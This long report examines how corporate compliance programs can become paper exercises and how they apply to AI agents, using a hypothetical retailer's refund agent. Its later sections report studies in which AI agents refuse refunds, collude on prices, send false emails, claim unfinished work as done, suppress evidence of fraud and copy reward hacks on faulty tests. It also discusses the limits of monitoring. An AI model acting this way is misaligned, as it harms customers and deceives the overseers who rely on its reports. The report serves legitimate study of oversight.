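A compliance program can come to exist only on paper through a series of fairly reasonable decisions by regulators, lawyers and managers, even if none of them plans to deceive anyone.

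### From a sign of care to the accepted standard

Suppose that 100 retailers use AI agents to handle refunds, and 20 of the retailers supervise their agents carefully. At first, 18 of the careful retailers and 4 of the careless ones have an AI policy and a head of AI compliance. A regulator investigating a violation can see the policy and the job title, but not how well the retailer supervised its agent a year ago. The policy and title are good evidence of careful supervision, because 18 of the 22 retailers that have them (82%) are careful.

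Lawyers notice that retailers with a policy and a head of AI compliance receive lower fines, and advise their clients to get both. Both are cheap, so careless retailers get them too. Soon all 20 careful retailers have them, but so do 70 careless ones. Only 22% of the retailers with a policy are now careful, so the regulator learns almost nothing from seeing one. But because nearly every retailer has one, having a policy is now industry practice, and a retailer without one looks negligent.

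Krawiec argues that much of US law on compliance programs developed roughly as follows. Legislators and courts reward "effective" programs or "reasonable" care without fully defining them. Lawyers, consultants and compliance staff fill in the details, and they have an interest in recommending elaborate programs because they sell or run them. Courts and regulators then accept the practices that have become common. Companies that profit from breaking the law can therefore get lower penalties without committing fewer violations, and honest companies have to buy formal structures they may not need.

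Her clearest examples come from sexual harassment law. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some cases where a supervisor harasses an employee. To use it, they must prove that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. The Court never said that having a policy was enough to meet this test.

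Some lower courts treated a written harassment policy as nearly enough to protect an employer from liability. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used and a two-hour training session. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, the court held that an employee's informal complaints to three managers did not count as notice to the company, because its policy named other channels for complaints. Another court held that an employer with only a general anti-discrimination policy could never show reasonable care, because it had no policy specifically about sexual harassment.

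These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, provide better evidence from a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions issued between 1965 and 1999. They distinguished judges who only mentioned a structure, such as a grievance procedure, from those who inferred from its presence that the employer had not discriminated. This inference, which they call deference, became more common over time. It was most likely when the employee had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly. The last finding fits the theory well, since people most need visible signs when they cannot see the thing itself.

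Deference also seems to help employers win. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which analyzed the same set of opinions, found that employers did much better when judges relied uncritically on formal structures. The structures may not have decided those cases, because a judge who already thought a claim was weak might have cited them as an extra reason to reject it.

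### Moving the blame to junior staff

Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that sentencing credit also changes who takes the blame. A company can lose the credit if senior managers were involved in the offense, so it gains by showing that a junior employee acted alone. A policy and a signed training record help it do that. Laufer compares this to buying insurance, because the company spends just enough on compliance to shift liability to its employees and sees any further spending as waste.

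Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else bears part of the loss. Laufer expects the same of a company that has moved its liability to its staff, especially if its senior managers "wink" at violations. For example, they might set targets that employees cannot easily meet within the law, and then avoid finding out how employees met them. In one survey Laufer cites, 45% of employees felt pressure to cut corners and only 37% were comfortable reporting misconduct.

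The bank Wells Fargo is a later example. By September 2016 it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for misconduct that included opening accounts customers had not asked for. In 2017, investigators working for its independent directors put much of the blame on aggressive sales targets and criticised managers for treating the problem as individual wrongdoing. Despite the dismissals, the bank agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

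Laufer's article presents an argument without testing it empirically, but one result from the workplace safety study by McKendall and her colleagues supports it. Krawiec points out that companies with more of the structures the sentencing guidelines recommend had more wilful and repeat violations, the kinds managers are most likely to know about. But again, earlier violations may have prompted the larger programs.

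The retailer could shift blame in the same way. It might assign one employee, on top of another job, to check all 20,000 refusals its refund agent issues each year. The employee could not do this properly, but the retailer would have someone to blame when the agent misled customers.

### Why companies do not find out whether their programs work

A company that wanted a real program could still end up with a paper one if it measured the wrong things. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), Hui Chen, who had advised federal prosecutors on compliance programs, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School criticised companies for judging training by the share of employees who complete it. If all the retailer's customer service staff finished a course on supervising AI agents, the retailer would still have to check whether they had become better at spotting wrongful refusals.

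Better measurement also carries a legal risk. *Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020) argued that companies seldom test their programs rigorously, partly because opponents could use a bad result against them in court. Regulators have added to the problem by rewarding programs without requiring such tests. Arlen and Kraakman described much the same problem with monitoring, but here companies avoid learning whether their programs work as well as whether violations have occurred.

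Fear of creating evidence against the company can also make a program worse. Krawiec describes how this happened to some diversity training in the United States. Trainers encouraged managers to discuss stereotypes openly, and in a 1992 case against the supermarket chain Lucky Stores, the court admitted what managers had said as evidence of discrimination. Lawyers then advised companies to discourage such discussion and to prepare training materials with litigation in mind. The new courses reduced companies' legal risk but may well have taught managers less.

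Repeated violations ought to reveal a compliance program that does not work. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, argued in *Coordinating Compliance Incentives* (2017) that authorities often miss the pattern because each enforces its own area of law. A company that pays a bribe, then misleads investors and later fixes prices might look like a first offender to three different authorities, even though all three offences came from the same weak program. Martinez wants authorities to coordinate so they can recognise repeat offenders and demand broader reform.

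An authority may take years to discover that a promised compliance program is inadequate. In January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecuting the aircraft manufacturer Boeing for fraud related to the 737 MAX, and Boeing promised to strengthen its compliance program. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate program. Boeing disagreed, and the department later dropped the case in return for a new agreement.

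### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest example involving AI, although it imposes a duty and offers no compliance credit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit of each tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The main result is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

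*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined whether employers had published audit reports and notices for job applicants. In late 2023, 155 student investigators searched for these documents as an applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 with job openings in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

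This does not prove that most of the others broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and some may have sent their notices by email. An employer can also decide that its tool is not covered. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, but only one might need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

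Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then not published them. That could be rational, because the penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a bad ratio might lead to a much more expensive discrimination claim.

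The published audits also had serious gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all the audits the researchers could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked information about some applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The tool would then have selected 42 of 140 women, and the true ratio would be 0.6. The paper showed that missing data could often have concealed a ratio below 0.8.

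The city did little to find such problems. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

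If the city had offered lower penalties to companies whose published audits met its requirements, 31 of the 32 would have qualified based on the city's own review. The example also suggests that formal requirements are not always easy to enforce. The regulator only had to read some short documents, and it still missed most of the problems in them.

### Whether formal programs can become real

Defenders of compliance credit can reply that prosecutors have learned from these criticisms. In its guidance, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2020 to ask whether a company has evaluated how training affects its employees' behaviour. It also tells them to ask whether the company tests its hotline, for example by following a report from start to finish. These are much better questions than whether the training and the hotline exist. But the company supplies most of the answers, often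 through lawyers who know what prosecutors want to hear, so the questions are useful only if prosecutors ask for the underlying evidence.

Another reply is that a structure adopted for appearances can become useful. A head of AI compliance whom the retailer appointed to impress the CMA might start reading customers' complaints and insist on changes to the refund agent. Susan Sturm, a law professor who studied efforts to reduce discrimination at Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot, argues that lasting solutions must suit each workplace and that the law should leave companies room to develop them. Sturm also recognises that courts may approve ineffective procedures. Krawiec accepts the case studies' results but doubts that three companies are typical.

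*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined federal data on each workforce with a survey of when employers had adopted seven kinds of diversity program, and measured how the proportions of white women, Black women and Black men in management changed afterwards.

Making particular people responsible for progress on diversity, through measures such as affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff, had the broadest effect. After a workplace set up a committee, for example, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by about a quarter. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity had the least effect, but they worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible.

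As in the pollution research, a change of leadership might explain both the new measures and the improvement. The study also measured who became a manager, not how much discrimination took place. Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* gives further reason for caution, describing the apparent failure of diversity as a central finding of this field. The differences between the measures still matter, because a judge who gave equal credit for a training course and a committee with real responsibility would be rewarding one measure that probably did little and one that probably helped.

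### Telling a working program from a paper one

The best evidence of a working program is a test of its results. For the retailer, that means checking a random sample of the agent's refusals, correcting the agent, and checking again. The sample must be random because a retailer that chose which refusals to test could publish only favorable results, as some New York employers may have done with their audits. Someone must also check the test itself, and an auditor who depends on the retailer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

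A working program also gives someone the authority to act on bad results. The head of AI compliance should be able to suspend the refund agent without permission from the head of customer service, whose budget benefits when the agent refuses refunds. The diversity research supports giving someone clear responsibility, but a company can easily grant the title without the authority. A regulator should therefore ask how that person has used the authority.

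Finally, bad results need to have consequences for managers as well as junior staff. If the retailer dismissed the employee who missed the false statements but paid a bonus to the manager who had cut the number of reviewers, its other managers would learn that reviewing refusals was not important. A regulator can look for decisions the company would rather have avoided, such as repaying customers, delaying a new agent or withholding a bonus. If two years of reviews had led to no such decision, the regulator should find out why before giving the retailer any credit.

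## What changes when an AI agent, not an employee, does the wrong

A traditional compliance program assumes that people commit the violations. The company screens job applicants, trains those it hires, limits what they can do and disciplines those who break the rules. Each measure has an equivalent for AI agents, and some work better than the originals. But agents fail in ways that employees don't. When an agent breaks the law without any human knowing, there may be no crime, and so no criminal penalty to reduce.

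### What each part of the program becomes

Employers screen applicants by their past because they usually can't watch them do the job first, but a deployer can test its agent before using it. The retailer could send its refund agent thousands of invented requests and count the wrong answers. If the agent misstated the returns policy in one of every 1,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of producing at least one mistake. The test would still miss mistakes that arise only in situations its designers did not think of.

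Instructions and configuration replace training. A clerk may forget a course on consumer rights, whereas the retailer can include the returns policy in the agent's instructions for every conversation and correct it within minutes. But an agent may not follow its instructions, and some agents can change them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had email accounts, controlled their own virtual computers and could edit the files containing their instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some disclosed sensitive information. A refund agent needs far less freedom, so the study is better evidence of which failures are possible than of how often they would occur.

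A company can limit what an AI agent does through software permissions, which are easier to enforce than limits on an employee's job. A clerk who must not pay refunds above $200 might do so anyway, but a retailer can set its payment software to reject any larger refund the agent requests. Permissions cannot prevent every violation, because the agent needs some freedom to do its work. For example, it has to write to customers, and it can mislead them in those messages.

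A company also cannot give its agent permission to use other people's systems. The National Law Review describes a court ruling about an agent that entered a user's password-protected account on a shopping site. The court found that the user's permission was not enough without the site's. The retailer's agent might break the law by logging in to a rival's site to compare prices, even if it stayed within the retailer's limits.

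When a retailer dismisses a dishonest clerk, it removes one person and warns the others. An AI agent has no wages or career to lose, so the retailer can only change its instructions, narrow its permissions or stop using it. This is often quicker than disciplining a person, and it can correct every copy of the agent at once. But Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and for reasons people cannot interpret.

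The company's disciplinary measures therefore still have to cover the people who chose, configured and supervised the agent. According to Haynes Boone's *Best Practices for Addressing the DOJ's Expectations for AI Risk Management*, prosecutors already ask how a company enforces accountability for its use of AI and how it trains employees to use it.

### Where the comparison fails

Identical copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the retailer's 100 refund clerks has an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding a new returns policy. On average, two clerks will get it wrong, and there is almost no chance that all 100 will. If the retailer replaces them with 100 copies of one agent, there might be a 2% chance that every copy gets it wrong. The average is still two, but the worst plausible case is much worse.

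Copies of an AI agent share a model and a set of instructions, so a reviewer who finds a false statement in one copy's conversations should suspect that the others have made it too. This makes errors easier to find and more urgent to correct. The copies do not behave identically, though, because a model's output varies with the customer's wording and partly by chance.

A vendor's update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a simulated vending machine business run by Andon Labs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If the retailer's vendor switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5, the retailer could end up with an agent that paid almost nothing in refunds, even with the same instructions and permissions.

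Two versions from one developer would probably differ less than this. Even so, test results from before an update come from a system the retailer no longer uses. The retailer could ask its vendor for notice of updates and the right to keep the old version until it has repeated its tests.

The deployer also can't inspect the model. Shapira and colleagues distinguish what the model's provider controls, such as training and built-in constraints, from what the agent's owner controls, such as instruction files, permissions and settings. The retailer sees only the part it controls. An employer can't see into a clerk's mind either, but it can usually get a useful answer by asking the clerk what happened. Asking an agent is less reliable. In several cases Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, including deleting confidential information that was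 still accessible.

A regulator can reasonably expect a deployer to know what its agent did, and to have checked this against evidence other than the agent's own report, such as payment records. It should not expect the deployer to explain why the model went wrong.

### Violations that nobody ordered

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes agents that people design for unlawful purposes from agents that break the law despite a benign design. A company that builds an agent to commit fraud deserves no compliance credit, so the important question is how often ordinary business agents break the law without being told to.

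Harvard professor Eugene Soltes and doctoral student Harper Jung studied AI agents that ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that the agents were told to maximise profit but not whether to obey the law. Some refused to pay customers' refunds, and some colluded on prices. Soltes said the misconduct "was not an accident" but a deliberate way to increase profits.

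*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such behaviour was in the same simulation. Four agents usually competed at one location. Each started with $500, set its own prices, bought stock and could email its rivals. The researchers used an AI model to classify 2,583 of these emails, and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude.

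By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and such emails appeared in all 20 runs. Most of the misaligned emails contained false claims. In one of the collusive emails, an agent proposed that competitors charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. If two human shopkeepers had agreed to this, that would have been textbook price-fixing.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email if they were short of stock (1.58 times the odds) or had just received such an email (1.65 times). Li and colleagues found no sign that more capable models did this more or less often. An AI model judged which emails were misaligned, but the researchers got similar results with models from two other developers.

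This is good evidence that agents can do such things without being asked, but weaker evidence about real businesses. Soltes and Jung drew on the same simulation, so neither study independently confirms the other. A false claim to a rival about stock levels may not be illegal. A sensible deployer that told its agent to maximise profit would also tell it how to behave.

Such instructions do not always help. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment with pricing agents in a simulated market, where the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged about $1.93. Agents told to maximise profit charged an average of $1.67. When the instructions also told them to avoid collusion, the average rose to $1.90. Their profits fell, so they were probably pricing badly rather than colluding more successfully, but customers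 would still have paid more. Telling the agents that people would monitor both their behaviour and their reasoning lowered the average to $1.57.

Other text an agent reads can also undermine its instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve models act as a company's purchasing agent. Specifying the penalty for a violation could backfire, because some agents then weighed the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule. Pressure from managers and colleagues also caused large compliance failures, although employees could sometimes persuade a rule-breaking agent to comply.

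Claude Opus 5's treatment of refunds fits this pattern. In one run, TechRepublic reports, it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. If a manager at the retailer added "refund costs are too high this quarter" to the agent's instructions, the agent might respond much as employees do to the managers' winks Laufer described.

Agents may also help hide violations. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where an agent working to maximise a company's profit came across evidence of fraud and violent crime. In most instances, the agent suppressed the evidence to protect the company. A company's hotline relies on employees willing to report wrongdoing, and a deployer should not assume its agents will report it too.

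### How cheating spreads between agents

Disciplining employees works partly by example, since those who see a colleague fired for a violation are less likely to copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that such an example can make AI agents more likely to copy the violation.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered the plans in advance. In the basic set-up, agents solved programming problems, but one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of each other's code.

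The table below gives results from several of the experiments.

| The agent's situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, which an auditor would consider excellent. But a third of the agents that saw those cheats later cheated too. They may have learned from the rejected code how to pass a test that code written without cheating could not pass.

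In the first round of the team experiments, 33% of agents cheated, even though the shared record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which did not permit cheating but stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

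Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once agents could see a successful cheat in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. Giving the work to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely than others to cheat on their next problem (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

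The retailer could have the same problem. Suppose copies of its refund agent can read notes on earlier cases, and the software marks a case as resolved when the customer stops writing. One copy falsely tells a customer that he has no right to a refund, the customer gives up, and the software marks the case as resolved. Other copies may then read the note on that case and repeat the answer. Besides correcting the first copy, the retailer would need to delete the note, restart the copies that had read it, and stop counting a customer's silence as success.

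Vaid's results may not carry over fully to this kind of work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, cheating broke an instruction rather than a law, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The spread of cheating also varied between problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

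Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A deployer should therefore test its own arrangement of agents rather than rely on the developer's name, and should test agents together if they will work together.

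### The Justice Department's memo of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memo about compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memo refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the name that a September executive order told federal agencies to use. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memo's definition of the term is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The retailer's refund agent would fall within it.

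The memo supplements the Justice Manual and the *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. It creates no new legal duties and requires no particular technology, test, record-keeping method or compliance structure. The department's Super Intelligence Task Force may revise it as the technology changes.

Blanche starts from the principle that using AI does not change the elements of an offence. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make anyone criminally liable, but a company cannot escape liability by giving a task to an AI system. The people responsible must still have had the state of mind that the offence requires, such as knowing participation or, for some offences, wilful blindness. For example, if the retailer's supervisors knew about the false refund statements and let them continue, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that the agent wrote the messages.

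According to the memo, a prosecutor's finding that a company's controls are deficient does not necessarily prove intent or any other element of an offence under most statutes. Robinson mentions the Bank Secrecy Act as an exception. That law requires banks to have programs against money laundering, so a bad program can itself be a violation.

Misconduct does not prove that a program was ineffective. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may credit a program that gave suitable attention and resources to AI risks "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Finding a violation in time to correct and report it can be strong evidence that the program worked.

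This part of the memo may make companies a little less afraid to test their agents. Garrett and Mitchell argued that companies avoid rigorous tests because opponents can use bad results against them. A retailer that recorded weaknesses in its controls now has some assurance that prosecutors will not treat the record as proof of intent. It has no such assurance from customers' lawyers or civil regulators, who are more likely than prosecutors to pursue it over refunds.

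Prosecutors are to ask the same three questions about design, resources and practice that they ask about any other program. When a company has delegated work to AI, they should examine what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Setting permissions and telling the system to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a program is effective, and the experiments on cheating and pricing support this.

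Blanche also wants prosecutors to consider whether the company's records reliably show what its people and AI systems did. Smalley adds that companies should be ready to explain how managers learn of and respond to incidents, and that prosecutors will consider how well a company's leaders seem to understand the risks. When the Department of Justice announced the memo, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, recommended limiting agents' authority, monitoring their effects in real time and welcoming independent tests.

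The memo gives deployers more detail than the 2024 guidance did about what prosecutors will look for. It says prosecutors "may" give credit for a good program but doesn't specify a percentage. It also doesn't bind judges or the FTC. A judge sentencing a company must still apply the seven requirements in the sentencing guidelines, which the Commission wrote with human offenders in mind.

### When there is no criminal penalty to reduce

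Blanche's first principle limits the effect of compliance credit in criminal law, because there is often no penalty to reduce when no human had a guilty mind.

In the earlier example, the average penalty for a detected violation would fall from $50 million to $5 million if someone at the retailer had the necessary knowledge in only one violation out of ten. Without a program, the retailer would then expect to pay $0.2 million a year, less than the $0.5 million the program costs, so even a complete waiver of the criminal penalty would not make the program worthwhile.

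Delegating to agents might also reduce the penalty when somebody is guilty. A company's culpability score rises if people with authority took part in the offence. But if an agent sets prices in place of a sales manager, there may be no such person, even though the agent has as much influence over customers as the manager would.

A company would be partly mistaken to think it is safer not to look. Reading the refund agent's refusals does not turn last week's false statements into fraud. Only letting them continue could do that, and a retailer that reads the refusals can stop them. Deliberate ignorance is also risky, because US courts can treat it as knowledge if someone believed there was probably a violation and took steps to avoid confirming it. But a retailer that never thought to check would not usually meet that test.

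In price-fixing cases, criminal charges may depend on finding an agreement between people. DLA Piper (2026) reports a Justice Department official's remarks about RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage settled a civil case in November 2025 and accepted limits on its use of landlords' data and a court-appointed monitor. The official warned that criminal charges remain possible in algorithmic cases if prosecutors can prove an agreement between competitors. Prosecutors could prove one if two shopkeepers told their AI agents to coordinate prices, but this would be much harder if the agents arranged it by email without either shopkeeper knowing.

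Compliance credit has more scope to reduce penalties under civil law. A 60% reduction in the CMA's maximum fine of £50 million would save the retailer £30 million, whether or not anyone knew what the agent was doing. The law firm Lewis Silkin thinks the CMA may well fine businesses that deploy agents, although the CMA's guidance does not offer them such a reduction.

Some civil laws lie between these extremes. A footnote in the December memo mentions the False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of whether the claim was true. If a clinic's billing agent charged the government for treatments that never took place, the clinic could be liable because nobody had checked the bills. Good monitoring might defeat the government's case altogether.

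### Proposals for closing the gap

Desai (2026) argues that existing technical and legal controls, together with steady improvements in aligning AI systems with human values, can be enough to govern agents without new legal doctrines. This is convincing for the refund agent, which consumer law already covers, but less so for crimes that require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an agent that has a lawful goal but commits a crime such as insider dealing to achieve it, possibly leaving nobody responsible. Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, want legislatures and enforcement agencies to settle who is culpable before such cases reach the courts.

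Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence of human fault, without making the system a legal person. The features are how it pursues goals (in place of intent), how it predicts consequences (in place of foresight) and what safeguards it has (in place of care). The court would then map how the developer, deployer and user each contributed to the harm. For the refund agent, a court might consider whether the retailer had set a goal of reducing refunds, whether the agent's plans included a prediction that customers would give up, and what safeguards it had against misleading them.

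Under the proposal, a compliance program would matter because the retailer's safeguards would be direct evidence of its care. But the proposal relies on a substitute for actual intent. If the agent planned to mislead customers and nobody at the retailer knew, a fraud conviction based on the agent's plans would punish people for an intent none of them had. The approach seems better suited to civil claims where the court only has to decide whether the retailer was careless.

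Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. To be legally valid, an action would need the A-corp's digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to the owners. The A-corp would also hold the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. A fine would reduce those resources, which should give the agents a reason to obey the law.

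Agents seem to respond to penalties, but the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues suggests they may treat a penalty as a price. An A-corp might therefore obey the law only when it expected the fine to exceed the gain from breaking it, a problem companies already pose.

Arbel and colleagues respond to several other objections, including that A-corps treat software too much like people, that an AI system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop, and that AI-run companies could gradually take power from humans. A more immediate danger for customers is that the retailer could put its refund agent into an A-corp with almost no money, leaving those the agent misled with nobody worth suing. To prevent this, the law would have to require A-corps to hold minimum assets or keep the retailer liable as well.

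Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a public register that would link each agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal limits that the system checks whenever the agent acts. People who wanted to misuse agents would have little reason to register them, though. Blycha and colleagues also argue that unpredictability is a poor excuse, because enough agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that deployers should now foresee this kind of harm, even if they cannot foresee exactly how it will happen. That argument would help a customer who sued for negligence, but it would not establish a guilty mind in a criminal case.

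A more modest reform would extend the UK's "failure to prevent" offences, which currently require a human offender, to AI agents. Parliament could make a company liable when its agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, unless the company proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) offers some support, noting that an agent's conduct can comply with or violate the law whatever the agent's legal status. The reform would create a penalty where none exists now, and companies would need a compliance program to avoid it.

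Fraud often differs from an honest mistake only in intent, which can be hard to establish for an AI agent. An agent that misstates a customer's rights might do so to save the retailer money or because it misread the policy. Its written reasoning may help show which, but as Vaid notes, such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. A civil penalty that does not depend on intent would avoid this problem. The regulator would need to show only that the agent misled customers, and could then set the fine according to how well the retailer had supervised the agent.

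## What monitoring would have to show

If the retailer's fine depends on how well it supervised its refund agent, the regulator needs a way to measure supervision. Even a company with a paper program can say that it monitors its agents, so the regulator should ask the retailer for figures on:

- the share of its agents, and of their actions, that it monitors;
- the share of violations that the monitoring catches;
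- the share of lawful actions that the monitoring wrongly flags;
- the time it takes to notice a violation;
- the number of alerts its reviewers receive, and the number they can read properly.

A company's confidence in its own controls is a poor substitute for evidence from monitoring. OODAloop describes a 2026 survey of 919 executives and practitioners by the software vendor Gravitee, in which 82% of the executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised actions by agents, but only 21% had a live view of what their agents were doing.

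### Which agents and actions the company monitors

To calculate its coverage, a company needs a complete list of its agents. The Paypers reports that 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had AI agents they did not know about. A company that doesn't know about an agent will leave it out of the calculation, so it can report 100% coverage in good faith when the true figure is lower.

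Companies often don't monitor even the agents they know about. *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that 750 technology leaders at large US and UK companies said 47% of their agents were not actively monitored or secured. *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (Radar Digital) cites a survey by the security vendor Salt Security in which only 12.5% of respondents fully tracked their agents' actions. The surveys measured different things, and security vendors benefit from alarming results, so the surveys are better evidence that monitoring gaps are common than of their exact size.

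A company with far more expertise than the retailer can also miss part of what its agents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

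The retailer can check its monitor's coverage against a system that the monitor does not control. If payment records show 50,000 refunds and the monitor examined 46,000, coverage is 92%, and someone should find out which agent paid the other 4,000. But even 100% coverage would not show that the monitor detects violations.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Suppose a much larger retailer's refund agents take a million actions a month, counting every message, order search and payment. If 0.05% of these actions, or 500, are violations, a monitor that catches 90% of them raises 450 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,500 lawful actions, it raises 9,995 false alarms. The retailer receives 10,445 alerts, only 4.3% of which identify violations.

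A vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor's 1% false alarm rate even though 96% of the alerts the retailer's reviewers checked would be false. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the actions.

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 870 hours a month, or roughly six full-time reviewers. If the retailer has only two reviewers, with 300 hours a month between them, they can read about a third of the alerts. Unless they can tell which alerts are most likely to be real, they will find about 155 violations, or 31% of the total, even though the monitor flags 90%.

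They could try to read every alert by spending less than two minutes on each. That would probably make the review worse, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually stop exercising independent judgement, and the same could easily happen to people who dismiss its alerts.

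The retailer could reduce the load by making the monitor less sensitive, or by having another AI system check the alerts before people see them. The table compares these options using invented but plausible rates.

| Arrangement | Violations that reach a reviewer | Total alerts | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 450 of 500 | 10,445 | 4.3% | 870 |
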